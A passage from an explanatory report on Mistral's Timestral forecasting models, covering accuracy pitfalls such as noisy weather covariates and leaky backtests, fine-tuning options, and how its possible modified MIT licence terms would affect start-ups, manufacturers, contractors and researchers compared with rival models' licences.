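This failure is easy to overlook because the forecasts can be good for months. It shows when the season changes and the errors have the same sign for weeks, as when a model that has only summer data keeps forecasting temperatures that are too high in October. A simple check is to compare the model's accuracy with that of using the value from a year earlier, if available, as the forecast. If the year-old value is more accurate, the operator should supply more history, or hourly or daily averages so that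 more months fit into the context.

### Covariate forecasts that are less accurate than in testing

A known-future covariate such as the weather is usually itself a forecast. In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) measured how much errors in such covariates affect forecasts of electricity demand. They used five years of hourly data each from New England's grid operator, California's grid operator and an anonymous North American utility. The covariates included temperature and, in California, solar and wind generation. They tested Chronos-2 and several other models, but not Timestral.

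The experiment imitated inaccurate covariate forecasts by adding random noise to the covariates' future values. For each covariate, the noise had a standard deviation 0.5, 1 or 5 times that of the errors from an ARIMA model fitted to that covariate. The table shows the average percentage error of Chronos-2 without fine-tuning.

| Future covariates | New England | North American utility | California |
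|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44% | 2.86% | 2.72% |
| Exact | 1.92% | 2.31% | 2.47% |
| Noise of 0.5 | 2.21% | 2.43% | 2.76% |
| Noise of 1 | 2.80% | 2.62% | 3.25% |
| Noise of 5 | 9.14% | 5.47% | 5.65% |

Exact future covariates helped everywhere, most of all in New England, where they included the grid operator's forecast of the next day's demand. With the heaviest noise in the covariates, errors were at least about twice as high as with no future covariates. In California, even the lightest noise canceled the benefit.

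A likely reason is that the past values of the covariates were exact. The model could find a close relationship between temperature and demand in the context, but then applied it to future temperatures that were wrong. At a noise level of 1, TimesNet, a network that Kaljevic and colleagues trained from scratch on each dataset, had a lower error than Chronos-2 on all three datasets, whether or not Chronos-2 was fine-tuned. But at a level of 5, TimesNet also did worse than it had without future covariates.

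Kaljevic and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in their study was independent from hour to hour. Real weather forecasts can be several degrees too warm for a whole day, so the exact break-even points will differ in practice. Timestral may respond differently from Chronos-2, but it is exposed to the same problem because it receives covariates as plain numbers, with no indication of how certain they are.

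A sign of this problem is that the model's largest errors fall on days when the weather forecast was also wrong. Its forecast ranges also tend to be too narrow on those days. An operator can reduce the problem by storing old weather forecasts and using them, instead of the measured weather, as the covariate's history. The context then shows how well demand follows the forecasts, and the model may give them less weight. The operator can also run the model without the covariate to check whether it helps at all.

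### Backtests that use information from the future

In a backtest, the operator picks past dates, makes a forecast for each from the data available at that time, and compares it with what happened. The measured accuracy is too high if a forecast uses any later information.

Measured weather is probably the most common example. In the New England data, the model's error would be 1.92% in a backtest with exact covariates, but 2.80% in use if the covariates had a noise level of 1. In California, adding the covariates would reduce the error in the backtest but increase it in the live system.

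Other leaks are harder to spot. A database may contain corrected sales figures that replaced the first ones weeks later. A program that fills gaps by drawing a line between the readings on either side uses the later reading, which may be from after the forecast date. Choosing the model size, context length or covariates on the months used for the final score also inflates that score. Kaljevic and colleagues may have done this to a small extent. They tried several context lengths for each pretrained model and kept the best, but don't say whether they compared them on the validation data or the test year.

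Their other precautions are worth copying. They kept the training, validation and test periods in time order. For the models they trained themselves, they rescaled future covariates using statistics from the context alone. They also checked the published training data of each pretrained model for overlap with their datasets. That check isn't possible for Timestral, because Mistral hasn't named its real training data. Thierry and Rochet allow for such overlap in TW3Cast by requiring a model that saw a series in training to win the backtest by a larger margin.

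A leak shows up as a gap in accuracy between the backtest and the first weeks of live use, often largest for the series that depend most on covariates. The operator should also count how many outcomes fall below the 90% quantile. If the share is close to 90% in the backtest but 75% in live use, the live data differs in some way from the backtest data, and alerts set at that quantile will fire two and a half times as often as planned.

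### Fine-tuning through Forge and the released code

When zero-shot forecasts aren't accurate enough, Mistral offers to adapt Timestral to a customer's domain through Forge. Petralia and colleagues report no results for a fine-tuned Timestral, so any estimate of the likely gain has to be based on experience with other models.

Kaljevic and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 for 1,000 steps on about three and a half years of demand data. This lowered its percentage error by about 6% when it had no future covariates and by 13% to 14% when it had exact ones. Fine-tuning therefore seems to help a model use covariates in particular. For the North American utility, however, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the original when the covariates were noisiest.

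Fine-tuning can take little computation. For TW3Cast, Thierry and Rochet report that each fine-tuned candidate took minutes of GPU time and a few megabytes of storage, and they kept a candidate only if it won a backtest. Choosing the data may require some caution. In a larger effort, Khwaja and colleagues fine-tuned the largest Toto 2.0 model for GIFT-Eval, and only 15% of the training mixture came from the benchmark's own training data. The rest was other real and synthetic series. They also cut the learning rates, which set the size of each update, to about a tenth of their earlier values. Mixing in other data can keep a model from losing its general ability while it adapts.

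Mistral has released inference code for zero-shot forecasts with any combination of targets and covariates. Without changing the model, a company can, for example, add alert thresholds, average the forecasts with those of other forecasters, or build a table that assigns the best size to each group of series. An engineer could also write a program to train the downloaded parameters, as far as the licence allows. Fine-tuning needs only one forecast block after each context, as in normal use, and the pinball loss is simple to program. The engineer would have to find suitable learning rates by experiment, since Petralia and colleagues don't publish theirs.

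Some competitors make fine-tuning easier. Chronos-2's software library supports it, which was one reason Kaljevic and colleagues chose the model. NXAI takes an approach closer to Mistral's and reserves fine-tuning for TiRex-2 Pro, as Podest and colleagues note on the page for the open version.

The released code also does not provide the full system that Mistral proposes for a plant. In that system, Timestral monitors the sensors continuously, and when it flags an anomaly, language-model agents search maintenance records and shift logs for the cause. Running the agents only after an anomaly saves computation. One step compares the current signals with past failures using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each stretch of data. Petralia and colleagues describe using Timestral's internal representations for this as future work, so a plant that wants the whole system today would have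 to develop and test that step itself.

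## What the licence allows

Timestral's parameters (weights) have a modified MIT licence, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral AI lance Timestral, une famille de modèles de prévision* (2026). The article doesn't quote the terms, and they can't be inferred from the name because Mistral has published at least two licences that fit it. The licence for Devstral 2, a coding model, withdraws all rights from companies above a revenue limit. The licence for Mistral Large 4, the company's largest language model, has no revenue limit but restricts companies that sell access to hosted models.

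The terms that apply to Timestral are those in the licence published with its weights. The cases below use the Devstral 2 licence as a guide, so they show only what Timestral's licence may require.

### Open-weight and open-source

Open-source is a stricter term than open-weight, which means only that a model's weights can be downloaded. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition, requires that a licence let anyone use, change and share the software for any purpose. The licence may not discriminate against people or groups, which rules out a revenue limit, or against fields of activity, which rules out a ban on commercial use.

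Mistral uses the term "open-source" loosely. On the model page for Medium 3.5, a language model, it calls its modified MIT licence "open-source" and in the same sentence mentions exceptions for companies with large revenue. Those exceptions mean the licence is not open-source by the usual definition.

For AI models, the Open Source Initiative also asks for the training code and a detailed description of the training data. Mistral has published so little about the training that Timestral would not meet these conditions even with a standard MIT licence.

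The inference code can have a different licence from the weights. The Devstral 2 licence covers the weights and their documentation and doesn't mention software. Star History's *mistralai/mistral-inference* lists Mistral's general library for running its models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. If Timestral's code has similar terms, a company of any size could study it and reuse the network's design. The company would still have to get permission to use Mistral's weights or train its own.

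### How the revenue clause changes the MIT licence

The standard MIT licence gives everyone free permission to use, copy, change, distribute and sell the software. The only condition is that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. The software comes without a warranty, and the developer accepts no liability if, for example, a bad forecast leads to a damaged bearing.

Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) keeps all of this, applies it to a model's weights and adds a second condition. A user has no rights under the licence if their company or employer had worldwide consolidated revenue of more than $20 million in the preceding month. That is equivalent to $240 million a year if revenue is even from month to month.

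The clause depends on the size of the company, so a company above the limit is treated the same whether it forecasts one sensor as a trial or 100,000. Profit doesn't affect the limit, so a wholesaler with high sales and thin margins can exceed it while a more profitable software company stays under it.

Under the licence, a company above the limit can either ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse, or use the model through Mistral's hosted services. The text gives no price for either. The second option is available only if Mistral hosts the model, and the company would have to send its readings to Mistral, which removes one of the main reasons to choose a model small enough to run on site.

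The clause also covers modified versions and combined works, including those from third parties, so a large company can't avoid it by downloading a version that a smaller company has fine-tuned.

Simon Willison, a software developer, called Devstral 2's licence "janky" and quoted the revenue clause. The clause mistakenly refers to "this restriction in (b)", although the licence has no paragraph (b), only conditions numbered 1 and 2. The intended meaning is clear enough, but the licence has more serious gaps, which show up in some ordinary cases.

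### Five users and one limit

A start-up with revenue of $2 million a month has all the rights the standard licence grants. It can forecast its own data, fine-tune the model and sell the result, as long as it includes the notices.

The start-up may have trouble with large customers, though. Suppose it sells monitoring software that contains the model, and a customer above the limit installs the software on its own servers. That customer is using the model and needs its own rights, which the start-up can't grant. The start-up could instead run the model itself and send the customer only the forecasts. The licence doesn't forbid this, but it doesn't mention forecasts at all, so the start-up would be relying on an omission.

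The start-up's position is also less certain if a large group owns it. Consolidated accounts combine a company with its subsidiaries, and "your company" could mean either the start-up or the group.

A manufacturer with revenue of $25 million a month has no rights under the licence. The licence has no exception for evaluation, so the manufacturer would need Mistral's permission even to test the four models on a few hundred of its own time series. Mistral's sales staff would probably welcome such a test, but the manufacturer should get permission in writing first.

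An employee of that manufacturer who tries the model at home on local weather data has no rights either, because the employer's revenue counts under the clause and there is no exception for private use. Mistral seems unlikely to take action over a hobby project, but the wording is hard to read any other way.

The same wording could hinder independent tests of the model. Salesforce, whose researchers created GIFT-Eval, is far above the revenue limit, so its staff would need a licence to run Timestral and check Mistral's scores. Universities are employers too, and a large one can take in more than $240 million a year. But the text doesn't define revenue, so it is unclear whether research grants and public funding count.

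A contractor with revenue of $200,000 a month that works for the manufacturer is well below the limit, and the manufacturer is its client, not its employer. The contractor can run the model on its own computers and probably send the manufacturer the forecasts. Giving the manufacturer the model wouldn't help, because the manufacturer has no right to run it. It is less clear who the user is when a consultant works full-time at the plant, on the plant's computers. The manufacturer could argue that the consultant is the user, while Mistral could argue that the manufacturer is using the model through the consultant.

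The last case is a firm that grows after deploying the model. If its monthly revenue rises from $15 million at deployment to $21 million in May, it has no rights in June. The licence has no notice period and no exemption for systems already in use. If revenue falls below the limit again, the rights return a month later.

This monthly test can have odd results for seasonal businesses. A retailer that takes $15 million a month for 11 months and $30 million in December has revenue of $195 million a year, well below $240 million, but would still have to stop using the model every January. It might not know in time that it has to stop, because companies often finish a month's accounts some weeks into the next month. The licence also doesn't specify an exchange rate. Revenue of €18 million is $19.8 million at $1.10 per euro and $20.7 million at $1.15.

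A firm that expects to pass the limit should therefore agree on a commercial licence early or keep another forecasting model ready. Testing a replacement alongside Timestral takes little extra work, since both can use the same histories and backtest.

It is also unclear what counts as a "derivative". The clause clearly covers a fine-tuned Timestral. A system that averages Timestral's forecasts with those of three other models might count as a combined work, in which case a large company could not run any version that includes Timestral. It is even less clear whether the clause covers a new small network trained on Timestral's forecasts, as TimeTron was trained on the outputs of Chronos-2. Such a network would contain none of Mistral's parameters, but much of its accuracy would come from them.

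### The same cases under Mistral Large 4's licence

Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026, two weeks after Timestral. Large 4's licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, is also an adapted MIT licence, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Mistral Large 4*. It allows companies of any size to use, modify, retrain and redistribute the model, including commercially. However, companies that sell a "model as a service", directly or through an affiliate, need a separate licence from Mistral for every commercial use.

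A company offers a model as a service if outsiders can reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint (an address to which other programs send requests) and can largely control the inputs, the parameters or the training data. A forecasting service that accepts any series a customer sends would seem to fit this definition. A product that uses the model for a fixed function doesn't count, and a maintenance dashboard that shows expected pump temperatures would seem to be such a product. Cornelißen points out that the licence doesn't define how much control over the inputs is too much, so there are doubtful cases here too.

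If Timestral had this licence, most of the five users would be better off:

| User | With Devstral 2's revenue limit | With Large 4's hosting restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up, $2 million a month | May use and sell it | May use and sell it, unless it sells model hosting |
| Manufacturer, $25 million a month | Needs a licence from Mistral | May use it internally |
| The manufacturer's employee at home | Has no rights | May use it |
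| Contractor to the manufacturer | May use it, but can't supply a copy the manufacturer may run | May use it and supply a copy, unless it sells model hosting |
| Firm that grows past $20 million a month | Loses its rights the next month | Keeps its rights |

The revenue limit seems somewhat more likely for Timestral because Devstral 2 and Medium 3.5, which both came out before it, have a modified MIT licence that excludes companies with high revenue. Large 4's licence came later. But Mistral could already have written the newer terms by 15 October, or could have written different ones for a forecasting model. It would be well worth the manufacturer emailing Mistral to ask, since only one of the two licences would give it free use.

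### What the rivals permit

Le Fil IA reports that TimesFM-3 has a non-commercial licence and that Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0 are under Apache 2.0. The site's articles are machine-written and no person reads them before publication, so a company should confirm these terms on each model's own page. The t0 family reportedly uses Apache 2.0 too. Licences can differ between versions, however, and the comparison with Timestral requires the terms for t0-gamma specifically.

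Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell a model, whatever their revenue. Someone who passes on a copy has to include the licence and mark any files they changed, so it is almost, but not quite, use "without any constraints", as Mistral's developer documentation page *Model weights* describes it. Apache 2.0 also grants a licence to the contributors' relevant patents, whereas the MIT licence doesn't mention patents. This can matter to a large company, whose lawyers may worry more about a patent claim than about the notice requirements.

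TiRex-2 is a gated download on Hugging Face, so users have to log in and agree to share their contact details before they can get the files. Some developers of gated models also approve each request themselves. Gating only controls access, so a company also has to read the licence to find out what it may do with the files.

The table shows who may use each model commercially without asking the developer.

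| Model | Reported terms | Below $20 million a month | Above $20 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, if it has the revenue limit | Modified MIT | Yes | No |
| Timestral, if it has the hosting restriction | Modified MIT | Yes, unless the company sells model hosting | Yes, unless the company sells model hosting |
| TimesFM-3 | Non-commercial | No | No |
| Chronos-2 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
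| Toto 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| t0 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| TiRex-2 | Gated download | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence |

Le Fil IA ranks Timestral's licence as more permissive than TimesFM-3's and less permissive than Apache 2.0. This is right for the start-up. For the employee experimenting at home, Timestral's licence would be more restrictive than TimesFM-3's, because the revenue clause would forbid a private experiment that a non-commercial licence would normally allow. The same could be true for researchers at a large company, depending on how Google defines non-commercial use.

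### Large industrial users

In the launch post, Mistral describes industrial plants that plan capacity and spare parts across thousands of assets, and finance teams that forecast flows and volatility across thousands of accounts. Many such companies have revenue of more than $240 million a year. If Timestral has the revenue clause, they can't simply download the model and use it, though smaller companies could.

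This is less contradictory if Mistral sees the downloadable models partly as a way to find customers. A large manufacturer that wants fine-tuning through Forge, or help connecting forecasts to its maintenance records, will sign a contract with Mistral anyway, and that contract can include the right to use the weights. The clause is a bigger obstacle for an engineer at such a company who only wants to try the 28M model on an idle server, and who could start using Chronos-2 the same afternoon.

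The motive for the revenue limit is most likely commercial. Small users pay nothing and spread the model, while companies that can afford to pay have to negotiate. The reason Mistral has given for releasing weights doesn't explain the limit. When it released those of Large 4, it wrote that open models give developers, companies and institutions "the power to own, customize, and control their AI", but a company has less control than that if its licence can end from one month to the next because its sales went up.

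Mistral's past licences fit this explanation. It released some earlier models under Apache 2.0 and others under its Research License, which requires users to ask Mistral for permission for any purpose the licence doesn't expressly authorise. The revenue clause is a compromise between the two. It lets small companies use the model commercially without asking, but it is more restrictive than Apache 2.0. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code* describes the change as a break from Large 3 and Small 4, both released under Apache 2.0.

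A company above the limit can estimate how much a licence is worth for accuracy alone by comparing Timestral with the best model it can use freely. That is probably t0-gamma, the closest rival on the public benchmarks, if its licence is Apache 2.0. The electricity supplier in the earlier example pays penalties of €1 million a year. Switching from t0-gamma to Timestral-209M would save it about €5,000 a year if the error fell by 0.5%, the gap in MASE on GIFT-Eval, or €70,000 if it fell by 7%, the gap on industrial data. The supplier would have to test the models on its own data to know which figure is closer, and under the revenue clause it would have to ask Mistral before running that test.
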